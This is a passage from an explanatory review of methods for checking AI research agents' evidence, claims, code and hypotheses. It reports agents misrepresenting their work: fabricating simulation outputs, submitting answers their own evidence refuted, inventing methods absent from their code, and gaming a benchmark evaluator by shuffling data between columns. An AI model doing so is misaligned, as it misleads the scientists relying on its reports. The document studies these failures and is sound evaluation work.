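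The agent can also count the same evidence twice, an error that checking the arithmetic won't reveal. If it analyses the same mice again and enters the result as new evidence with the same two probabilities, the belief falls from 0.15 to about 0.06, even though the second analysis added almost no information. A reader can catch this only if the record shows that both results came from the same animals.

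Current models can do the arithmetic of updating beliefs, at least when someone supplies the probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented protein classes, a prior and an exact description of how each experiment behaved. Without a reasoning mode, all five models diverged from the correct answer after a few experiments. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it came very close. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro without code sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference calculation.

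An agent that computes its beliefs with a formula usually has to estimate the probabilities itself, and those estimates may be worse than its overall judgement. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared two ways of updating a belief on 80 forecasting questions. In one, a model read search results and stated an updated probability. In the other, a model rated how typical the results would look if the answer were yes and if it were no, and a formula combined the ratings. The stated beliefs scored 70.38 on a scale where chance is 50 and perfection is 100. The best version of the formula scored 65.73, even though Murphy had tuned it on the same questions to reduce double counting. Forecasting news events differs from testing a drug, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a computed belief is more accurate because it is easier to audit.

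A log could include both the agent's stated overall belief and the belief a program calculates from the agent's estimates for each piece of evidence. If the agent states 0.05 and the program calculates 0.15, a reader knows which step to question. Filbry and colleagues also favour keeping an explicit record of beliefs outside the conversation, partly because models often gave inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions in separate chats.

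*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) goes further and doesn't let agents set the number themselves. A separate program, the router, holds the beliefs and updates them by rules that the designers fix in advance. Under these rules, a message without validated evidence can't change which hypothesis leads, however many agents repeat it. This would stop a group of agents from settling on a conclusion about compound X just because they keep repeating it to each other. On 200 scientific claims, the method was 53.0% accurate, compared with 49.0% for a baseline without the rules, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. Alqithami also notes that a signature can prove where a piece of evidence came from but not that its label is right. If an earlier step had labelled the failed mouse trial as support for X, the router would apply its rule correctly and raise the belief.

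## Whether agents' conclusions follow from the evidence they record

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol makes an agent attach evidence to each change of belief, but the agent might have stated the same belief whatever the evidence had been. A careful reader can see when a conclusion contradicts the evidence in its trail. But when a conclusion agrees with evidence that played no part in it, for example because the model had learned the usual answer in training, the record may look exactly like that of a run that relied on the data, so it takes an experiment to distinguish the two.

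### An efficiency experiment that used more computing power

An early example of a visible contradiction is the efficiency experiment that Rasheed and colleagues use in their argument against plain logs. It comes from *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, which Sakana.ai announced in 2024. The team tested whether it could reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They supplied two starting ideas and working code for FunkSVD, a simple recommendation algorithm. The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, generated ten more ideas. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. In one that ran, the new method improved accuracy but used more computing resources, the opposite of its stated goal.

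According to Rasheed and colleagues, the manuscript's claim of improved efficiency was based mainly on accuracy. In their analysis, the plan simplified the goal, the evaluation measured the simplified version, and the automatic reviewer checked only whether the manuscript was consistent with itself. The abstract of the original evaluation reports the higher resource use but not the manuscript's wording. Rasheed and colleagues also describe the task as neural network training, which doesn't match FunkSVD, so their account may differ slightly from its source.

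The case is dated, because the evaluation used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and Sakana had added support for other models by the time Beel and colleagues published. But a different model wouldn't by itself add the missing check. The scaffold would have to store the goal as a condition and compare the measured compute use with it before accepting the paper.

### Unused evidence in a study of 25,000 runs

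Ríos-García and colleagues looked for failures of this kind across more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. In four domains, including molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to follow a known procedure. In three others, it had to infer something hidden, such as the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule or the layout of a circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

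The figures on how agents treated evidence come from a much smaller sample, apparently 626 traces. All of them used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls in one stream of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the three models under test, labelled the traces in two passes. It first marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment, with a supporting quote. It then drew links between them, for example from a test to its result, or from a result to a hypothesis that the result contradicted. Software searched the finished graphs for fixed patterns, including these four:

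| Pattern | What the graph contains | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Unused evidence | A result that informs no later judgement or hypothesis | 68% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no link to a test | 53% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence that leads the agent to replace a hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted an answer that contradicted the evidence it had recorded. The task was to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, in which the size of a signal indicates how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent correctly wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that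 simulations can have errors.

Most of the traces in the 68% are probably less dramatic than this. A trace counts towards that figure if it contains even one unused result, and the labelling rules treat every tool output as evidence, including a list of files, so longer traces have more chances to count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, although Claude solved far more of the tasks.

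The labelling may also inflate the rate. Claude had instructions to leave out any link it was uncertain about, and a result with no link from it counts as unused evidence. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels, but they seem to have judged the labels and links Claude supplied, so they could easily have missed links it should have included.

The 26% needs similar care, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after a refutation in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. (These rates come from the detailed results by model, but the accompanying text gives quite different ones, such as 4% for Claude's revisions.) The study is good evidence that agents often gather results and don't use them, but weaker evidence about how often this made a conclusion wrong.

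For systems that propose hypotheses, the most relevant figures come from the three domains where agents had to infer something hidden. Agents there left evidence unused in 60% of traces and made untested claims in 63%. All three models tested (the third was GPT-4o) are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so current rates may differ.

### What the 41.4% measures

According to the study's abstract, the base model accounts for 41.4% of explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. These percentages measure task success, not how the agents handled evidence in the traces.

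To calculate them, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave each model separate questions about knowledge and reasoning in each domain. They estimated the model's abilities from its answers with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. As before, σ converts a number to a value between 0 and 1. A second statistical model predicted success at the tasks from these abilities, along with the domain, the breadth of the problem, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions.

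Estimated reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the variation that this second model explains, and domain and breadth together account for 30.1%. An appendix gives 45.2% for reasoning and knowledge combined, so the base model's contribution is slightly larger than 41.4%. The reasoning share depends on how much the three base models differ in ability, so it doesn't mean that poor reasoning caused 41.4% of the failures. If the three had been equally able, the share would have been close to zero, however badly they all reasoned.

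The 1.5% comes from comparing two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling, in which the model issues its tool calls in a fixed format. Both add each step to one conversation. The study didn't test debate, specialist agents or elaborate planning, so it doesn't rule out that another scaffold would make agents use evidence better. Even the choice between these two sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS solved none of the surface-construction tasks with ReAct and all of them with tool calling. The model often produced malformed output, which probably explains much of the difference.

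Another experiment better supports the view that scaffolds have limited power. The team started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones, including the reasoning and the tool calls. In machine-learning tasks, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. In the tasks on molecules and ions, the agent improved only when it received nearly the whole successful run, and late steps from a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. An agent that takes over another's work may therefore repeat its mistake, even when the record contains enough evidence to reveal it.

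### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Suppose two agents leave identical logs. Each opens the study of cultured cells, quotes the fall in protein Z and concludes that compound X lowers Z. One agent would have reached a different conclusion if the study had reported a rise, but the other would have reached the same one because its model learned in training that drugs like X lower Z. We can't tell the agents apart from their logs, because they differ in what they would have done with other evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prove the general result that no evaluation of a single run, however detailed, can determine whether the answer depended on the evidence.

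Their solution is to change the evidence and run the agent again. They took 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies that measure gene activity in single cells. For each question they made three edited versions of the data:

- a neutral version, with the cells and genes in a different order and new identifiers
- a withdrawn version, without the evidence for the correct answer
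- a reversed version, in which the data support a different option

Before the runs, the researchers chose a statistic that would show which answer the data supported, and they recalculated it for every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also had to remove accidental clues. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header.

One question is which gene marker researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. The withdrawn version of the data omits PECAM1, and the reversed version swaps its measurements with those of PAX7, another answer option. All 16 runs on the original data gave PECAM1, and so did all 16 runs on the withdrawn version. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, reported that PECAM1 was missing and then chose it as "the only option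 left". Only five runs on the reversed version gave PAX7.

The agents were two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and a biomedical agent called Biomni. Their models are newer than those in the 25,000-run study, but the test doesn't replicate that study because it measures something different. Zhang and Li credit an agent with evidence-grounded accuracy only when, on the same question, it answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports insufficient evidence after the withdrawal, and follows the reversal.

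| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Biomni | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

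On average, the three Claude Code agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. After the withdrawal, they stated in 35% of runs that the question couldn't be answered from the data, but still gave the original answer in most of those runs. Chance explains little of this, because the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time both when the data were unchanged and when the edit was neutral.

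Prior knowledge seems to explain much of why the agents often failed to follow reversed evidence. On ten questions that named genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. They followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when the genes were named, so they had already been able to analyse the data before the names were replaced.

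### Objections to the withdrawal test

A scientist who found that a familiar marker had vanished from its usual cells might reasonably suspect the data, as Zhang and Li acknowledge. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, the agents followed it in only 67% of runs.

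The wording of some questions is a more serious difficulty. Read literally, the PECAM1 question is about what earlier researchers did, which editing the data can't change, so an agent that answered "PECAM1" from memory was still right. The test shows that the answer didn't depend on the supplied data, but this is a fault only if the agent's job was to analyse them.

Agents can also legitimately answer a multiple-choice question without the withdrawn gene, by using the remaining data to rule out the other three options. Evidence-grounded accuracy gives no credit for such answers, so it probably understates how much the agents used the data. Forcing agents to choose an answer also hid some appropriate caution. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data.

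The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around Opus 5.5's 59% rate of following reversals is wide, from 39% to 80%. Most of the questions concern well-known biology, whereas an agent that proposes a new hypothesis has no stored answer to fall back on. Zhang and Li tested four problems with synthetic genetic data, where memory offers little help. On these, the Claude agents' answers changed in step with the data 53% of the time, about as often as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other (47%). The agents' analysis was often imprecise, but there was no sign that they were clinging to an expected answer. They could still do so when a new hypothesis rests on familiar premises, such as the claim that high Z speeds up disease Y.

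A developer could adapt the test to the compound X report by removing the cell study from the search results and running the agents again. If the report still stated that X lowers Z, the claim didn't depend on that study. One rerun wouldn't be enough, because agents' results vary from run to run. When several studies support the same claim, the developer would also have to try removing them together. If two good patient studies each supported the claim about Z and Y, removing only one would leave the claim unchanged, even if the agent had relied on both.

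Each test needs a complete extra run, which takes a lot of computation for a system that works for hours. Rerunning only the agent that writes the report, with one source missing from its input, would take less. This would show whether the source affected the writing, but not whether it affected the earlier choice of hypothesis.

### What written reasoning leaves out

An agent's own account of why it reached a conclusion may not be a reliable substitute for these experiments. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) review the literature in *Research with AI Agents* and conclude that model-written explanations don't reliably reflect how an output arose. They cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models followed societal biases that didn't appear in their written reasoning, and later work that found the same behaviour in newer reasoning models.

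Experiments on this question use the same logic as the withdrawal test. A researcher might add a note to the prompt that a senior colleague favours compound X, then compare the model's answers with and without the note. If the note changes the answer, the researcher can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In that case, reasoning that discusses only protein Z is misleading, even if every sentence about Z is true.

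In the withdrawal test, agents that didn't mention a conflict in their explanations often admitted, when asked directly, that the support was incomplete. Each agent had to rate how far the data supported its answer. After a reversal, 84% of the runs that followed the new evidence claimed full support, compared with 13% of those that kept the original answer. In one run with swapped data, for example, Opus 5.5 explained that it had picked the gene HES1 by ruling out the alternatives, "not because the data show it".

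This information helps only if the person or program reading the record looks for it. Zhang and Li gave a language-model judge condensed records and the original answer key. Only about 12% of the time, the judge scored a run that followed reversed data higher than one that ignored them. When they told the judge that matching the key wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, the figure rose to 83%. The records were the same in both cases, so written records can reveal a good deal about poorly supported answers, even though they can't prove what caused them.

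Written reasoning can also influence what an agent does next. When Ríos-García and colleagues inserted the late steps of failed runs into new runs, the new runs usually failed too. The inserted steps included results as well as reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. But it is evidence that at least some of what a trace records affects the model's decisions instead of being added afterward.

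Lotz and Wenzel note that reasoning traces are usually too long for a person to review. They point instead to a decision-support system for cancer care that ties each intermediate step to a named source. A doctor can check those steps individually without reconstructing all of the model's reasoning.

### If the justification holds, does the cause matter?

That design suggests a reply to this line of criticism, which is that a reader can judge a justification on its merits, whatever led the agent to write it. If the cell study reports that X lowers Z in liver cells, it supports that narrow claim even if the agent wrote the sentence from memory and found the study afterwards. A reader who opens the study relies on it rather than on the agent's process, which Ríos-García and colleagues argue can't justify such agents' results. If the journal later retracts the study, the reader can tell which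 claim has lost its support without knowing what led the agent to make it.

For a single claim whose evidence the reader can inspect, this reply seems right. It doesn't explain how the agent chose the evidence. Suppose X has no effect on Z, and twenty laboratories have each run a test with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a fall. The probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

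Suppose twenty studies have tested a claim, and nearly all of them found nothing. An agent that began with the conclusion and searched for support could still cite a real study with a passage that supports the claim. If the agent had instead formed its conclusion after reading all twenty, it would have reported that nearly all found nothing. The reader can detect the difference only if the trail includes the studies that the agent found and didn't cite, or if someone repeats the search.

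The reply also doesn't settle how much an agent's verdict is worth to someone who won't repeat the analysis. The ten questions about named genes allow a rough calculation. When the data supported the original answer, the Claude agents gave it about 94% of the time. When the data supported another option, they still gave it about 36% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing that answer multiplies the odds that the data support it, rather than the other option, by

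0.94 / 0.36 ≈ 2.6.

When the gene names were hidden, the two rates were 91% and 4%, which raised the factor to about 23. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same in both conditions, but hiding the names made the verdict about nine times stronger as evidence of what the data contained.

Whether an agent's conclusion follows from its recorded evidence matters most when an experiment contradicts expectations. Suppose a laboratory finds that compound X raises protein Z, although earlier papers reported a fall. An agent that relies on those papers instead of the new data may report a fall, and the scientist would miss the experiment's main result. As a precaution, the laboratory can replace the names of the compound and protein with codes before the agent analyses the data, and keep the key in the evidence trail. But the agent then can't use its knowledge of biology to notice a mistake, such as a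 mislabelled column.

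## Automatic checks on references, claims, code and proofs

Withdrawal tests take too many resources to run on every claim. Programs that need fewer resources check one link of the evidence trail at a time. The table lists six such checks and what each can establish if the program makes no errors.

| Question | What the program compares | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference exist? | A reference with bibliographic databases | There is a work with that title or identifier |
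| Does the passage entail the claim? | One claim with one passage | The claim is true if the passage is |
| Does the number match? | A number in the report with a stored result | Some run produced that number |
| Does the code rerun as described? | The code with its reported score and written method | The described method produces the score |
| Does the hypothesis pass a statistical test? | Predictions with data | The data would be surprising if there were no effect |
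| Is the proof valid? | A formal statement with a formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms |

Only the checks in the last two rows bear directly on whether a hypothesis is true. The others examine the evidence trail behind it, and a false hypothesis can pass all four.

### Does the reference exist?

A reference checker looks up each entry in a bibliography and labels it as found or not found. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches Semantic Scholar, arXiv, OpenAlex and CrossRef by title, DOI and arXiv number. A language model then compares the whole entry with the records returned, which can expose a real DOI attached to an invented description.

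Meng and colleagues, who work at Google, ran this and other checks on 75 machine-written papers, 15 from each of five research systems, including their own, also called ScientistOne. The reference checker flagged 66 of 1,115 entries, and people confirmed every flag. The label "hallucinated" can be harsh, though. Three of the flagged entries came from a list of classic papers that ships with AutoResearchClaw, which gives a real 2013 paper the wrong title, "SGD with Momentum". A reader could probably still find that paper from its author and year.

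Meng and colleagues did not measure how many invented references the checker missed. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its checker flagged 94 of 100 invented references that had survived peer review at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. This checker searches only one index and can miss an invented reference that matches a record there, so searching several indexes should help.

The test included no genuine references, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because most references are genuine. Suppose 40 references in 10,000 are invented, which is roughly the rate on arXiv in August 2025. A checker that catches 94% of invented references but also flags 2% of genuine ones would flag about 38 invented references and 199 genuine ones.

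False alarms from citation checkers often have mundane causes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five public checkers and found them useful for early warnings, but the tools sometimes extracted references incorrectly, relied on incomplete records and gave inconsistent results. One of the five, *CheckIfExist* (2026), queries three online databases. Another, *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), can run offline on an ordinary laptop. This suits a reviewer with a confidential manuscript, although its stored records will lack the newest papers.

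A reference checker would catch the invented 2021 trial of compound X, but it would pass the patient study that the report cites for the claim that high Z speeds up Y, because that study is real.

### Does the passage entail the claim?

A program has to compare the claim with the text of the source to catch the misused patient study. It first needs to split the report into single claims. The sentence "X lowers Z in liver cells and reaches the affected tissue" contains two, and the cell study supports only one. A single verdict on the whole sentence would either reject the supported claim or approve the unsupported one.

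Language models usually split the sentences into claims, and they can drop conditions when they do. For example, "At high doses, X lowers Z and slows Y" might become "X lowers Z" and "X slows Y". A checker that receives only these two claims can't detect that the dose is missing.

PROClaim, the courtroom-style system for claims about COVID-19, splits each claim before its agents search for evidence. Its accuracy in three separate runs was 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the last run's weakness partly to small biases in how the model split the claims.

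Once the claims are separate, an entailment model or a language-model judge compares each with a passage and outputs a label such as "supports", "contradicts" or "neither". *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes a system with finer labels. The system finds the most relevant sentence in each paper, classifies the support or refutation as full or conditional, and lists any conditions, such as a small sample or a study in mice. The mouse study behind the claim about patients should therefore count only as conditional support.

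Two annotators checked about 300 citations from SciTrue and found the cited sentence or an equivalent in the source for 96.7% of them, compared with 74.8% for a search version of GPT-4o. SciTrue also runs on GPT-4o, so most of the improvement probably comes from its scaffold, including its restriction to academic papers. But finding a sentence in a paper is easier than deciding what it entails. The annotators needed only a bachelor's degree in science, and SciTrue's developers ran the comparison.

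How far can a scientist trust a judge's verdict on support? The available comparisons with people are mixed, and none pits a judge against specialists who read exactly the same passages:

- The judge in *DeepTRACE*, as noted earlier, agreed only moderately with human annotators.
- PROClaim's judges had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.4 with the benchmark's own labels in two of the three runs. They chose "refute" too often.
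- People reviewed 20 selected labels from the audit of XCIENTIST and three other systems, and kept 14. Five of the six changes were from "unverifiable" to "supported", after the reviewers found records that the automated audit had lacked. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the changes partly to missing evidence and partly to interpretation.
- Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, in *Plato’s Cave*, used agents to check up to 16 statements per paper and combined the results into a score for the whole paper. On 104 papers, the scores matched coarse quality labels only moderately well.

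A judge can also fail because it is given too little of the source. ScientistOne checks a claim about a cited paper against only the abstract. If the doses at which X has no effect appear only in the methods section, the broad claim that X lowers Z will pass. Meng and colleagues' final audit doesn't test citation support, and they call checking claims against full passages an open problem.

### What a good checker leaves behind

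A checker that is usually right can still leave a hypothesis in doubt. Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims and 10% are unsupported. If a checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it misses 20 unsupported claims, and 90 of its 170 flags are wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

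More than half of the 170 flags are false alarms, so deleting every flagged claim would remove 90 good ones. Among the 830 claims that pass, 20 are unsupported, or about 2.4%. That sounds safe for any single claim. If a hypothesis rests on ten passed claims and errors are independent, the probability that all ten are supported is

(810/830)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Without the checker, the chance that all ten claims behind a hypothesis are supported would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the check is well worth running. Even with it, more than one in five such hypotheses would rest on at least one unsupported claim.

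Errors may not be independent. If one misread paper underlies several claims, the 20 bad claims could all belong to two hypotheses. Out of 83 hypotheses with ten passed claims each, 81 would then be fully supported and two would have no support.

A second checker with the same error rates would catch 16 of the remaining 20 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's, and the probability for ten claims would rise to about 95%. If both checkers tended to miss the same errors, the second might catch none of the 20, and the probability would stay at 78%. Shared mistakes are the main worry when the judge and the author run on the same model, as they are with agents that review one another's work.

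Ding and colleagues note an early example from ChemCrow in 2023, where GPT-4, now an old model, couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own output. In the 75-paper audit, all five systems and the automatic reviewer that scored their papers ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewer recommended accepting only nine of the 75, so it didn't simply favor text from its own model. But Meng and colleagues still warn that language-model reviewers miss certain faults, such as misread scores.

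Neither case isolates the effect of the writer and checker sharing a model, because neither had a different model judge the same output. A better experiment would have two models each write claims and then judge all of them. If each missed more errors in its own claims than in the other's, sharing a model would be making the checker less accurate. As a precaution, PROClaim uses different models for its three judges than for the two agents that argue the case. The separation is incomplete, though, because each judge's model also has another role in the system, such as expert witness.

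### Does the reported number match the stored result?

Numbers are easier to check because a program can compare them without using a language model. ScientistOne's writing agent links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log. A program then extracts the number from the sentence and from the log line, and passes the sentence if they differ by no more than 5%.

In ScientistOne's 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims passed. Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures and found two to four real mismatches. Most of the others were extraction mistakes. In one, the program treated the 80 in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result.

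The 5% margin allows for rounding, but it can also let a meaningful error through. If the log records an accuracy of 84.0% and the paper reports 87.3%, the sentence passes because the difference is less than 4% of either number, even though those 3.3 percentage points might be the paper's whole claimed improvement.

A number in a paper can also match a stored result but come from the wrong experiment. In one paper by The AI Scientist-v2, the program chosen as the final solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which the system's files recorded for a variant tested in a later stage. A check that only tested whether some run had produced 25.39 would have accepted the reported score.

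One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scale runs from 0 to 1. The system had correctly calculated an internal quantity, a sum of squared lengths, but the paper presented it as the benchmark score. The paper was internally consistent, so a reviewer who read only the text might have found nothing wrong. Catching such errors requires a stored result that identifies the metric and the exact version of the code, and a checker that compares these as well as the number.

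### Does the code rerun, and is it the method described?

Rerunning the code exposes both of those papers. Meng and colleagues took each submitted program, ran it on the benchmark's official evaluator and compared the result with the score in the paper. Some evaluators give slightly different scores each time, so the team ran each evaluator five times and allowed a difference of up to

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|),

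where s̄ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. If the average is 100 and σ is 0.5, the allowance is 1.5%. A reported score of 101 would pass and 102 would fail.

A language model checked whether the paper describes the program that produced the score, which rerunning the code can't establish. The model compared the method section with the code several times, and the majority verdict counted. The check allowed simplifications but not a fundamentally different algorithm.

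| System | Score reproduced | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

The first column has a smaller total because scores on one task depended on hardware speed. The comparison favours ScientistOne, whose developers designed the audit and had to adapt the other systems to tasks those systems weren't built for. The AI Scientist-v2's low method score, for example, is partly due to leftover tuning code in its submissions. The table is more useful for showing how much the results of the two checks can differ. DeepScientist's scores nearly always reproduced, but only a third of its papers described the code correctly.

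A rerun can fail for reasons other than a made-up number. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs depended on helper files that were missing when the team ran them separately. Packaging those files with the programs would fix this.

The method check found a different problem in another AutoResearchClaw paper, whose score was within about 3% of the rerun's. The paper described a system called STAR, with a compact encoding for conflicts and a fast approximation of the cost of each schedule, but the code contained neither. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent works from a summary of the experiment and doesn't see the program's logic, so it apparently invented a plausible method. ScientistOne also failed once, despite having its own claim checker. It described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

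When a rerun misses a problem, it is typically that the program earned its score by cheating. On a task about arranging tables of data, AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne independently found the same trick of shuffling values between columns, which the evaluator didn't detect. The score in one of those papers reproduced perfectly. Five language-model judges also checked each program for rule violations. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so those two passed.

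Majority voting filters out random false alarms, but it also filters out correct warnings about faults that are hard to see. If each of five judges has an independent 40% chance of noticing such a fault, the probability that at least three notice it is only about 32%. It may be better to send a program to a person if even one judge reports a serious fault.

### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

A program can achieve its reported score even if the hypothesis behind it is false. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, which tests the hypothesis itself against data. POPPER takes a hypothesis in ordinary language and outputs "validated" or "not validated".

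POPPER tries to reject the null hypothesis that the proposed effect doesn't exist. One agent designs a test of something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true. A separate model discards tests that aren't relevant enough. Another agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if there is no effect.

The agents may run several tests and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. With ordinary p-values, stopping at a convenient moment raises the chance of a false positive. POPPER therefore converts each p-value p into an e-value,

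e = κ × p^(κ−1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. A small p-value gives a large e-value. If there is no effect, valid p-values are at worst evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the average e-value is at most 1.

POPPER multiplies the e-values together and counts the hypothesis as validated if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-positive rate the user will accept. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 10. If the null hypothesis is true, the product has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10, just as a gambler who starts with £1 and can make only fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching £10, whenever they choose to stop.

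In an example from Huang and colleagues, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The products of e-values they published fit κ = 0.5, which makes each e-value 0.5/√p, with the failed round contributing a factor of 0.5.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does ZAP70 bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
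| 2 | Does its activity rise and fall with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that alter its activity also alter the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do rare variants of ZAP70 affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product passes 10 in round 4, so POPPER validates the hypothesis. The unsuccessful first test halved the evidence, and later tests had to make up the difference.

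To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns of real data so that no true relationships remained. With α = 0.1, POPPER wrongly validated 8.2% to 10.3% of hypotheses across three sets of tasks. When they combined the p-values using Fisher's method, an older technique that doesn't account for this kind of stopping, the rate was 17.3% to 31.1%. POPPER also validated about 60% of the hypotheses that the researchers took to be true.

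### When the false-positive limit fails

The limit holds only if the smaller null hypothesis in each test is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true, and the agents can easily break this condition. Suppose POPPER tests whether X slows disease Y by checking whether X lowers protein Z. X might lower Z without slowing Y. A tiny p-value would then be valid evidence that X lowers Z, but POPPER would wrongly count it as evidence that X slows Y.

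The relevance check is meant to stop such tests, and it makes a large difference. Without it, the false-positive rate reached 34.0% on one set of tasks. But the check is imperfect. Three of the authors rated 90 proposed tests, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.55. The model rated 85% of the tests strongly relevant, and the authors rated 77% strongly relevant.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites a false positive from POPPER's appendix. An agent found that genetic variants were associated with a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, and wrongly concluded that the gene had a particular regulatory role. The association was statistically significant, but it was the wrong evidence for that conclusion.

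POPPER's false-positive rate also depends on the model. On the interleukin-2 tasks, it was 3.1% with o1 but 78% with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. Newer models may keep to the conditions more reliably, but the mathematics can't guarantee that any particular model will. The shuffled data are also an easier test than real data in one respect, because shuffling removes the misleading correlations, such as those caused by age, that often produce false findings.

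Nine computational biologists did the interleukin-2 tasks for comparison. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, with no significant difference in a small sample, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. POPPER worked only with existing databases, so a laboratory would still have to run any new experiment on compound X.

Even when the limit holds, it applies to one hypothesis at a time. Suppose agents propose 100 hypotheses and ten are true. With 60% power and a 10% false-positive rate, POPPER would validate, on average, six true hypotheses and nine false ones. A system that proposes many weak ideas therefore needs a stricter α or a method that controls the share of false results among those validated. Huang and colleagues leave such a method for future work.

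POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, whereas the philosopher Karl Popper, after whom it is named, argued that scientists should try to refute their own theories. If the evidence is weak, POPPER leaves the scientist's hypothesis unvalidated and never declares it false. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which each explanation comes with a next step and a predicted result, and a different result counts against the explanation. The system counts these contradictions instead of calculating e-values. This requires no statistical model of the data, but it lacks POPPER's limit on false positives.

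### Does a proof assistant accept the proof?

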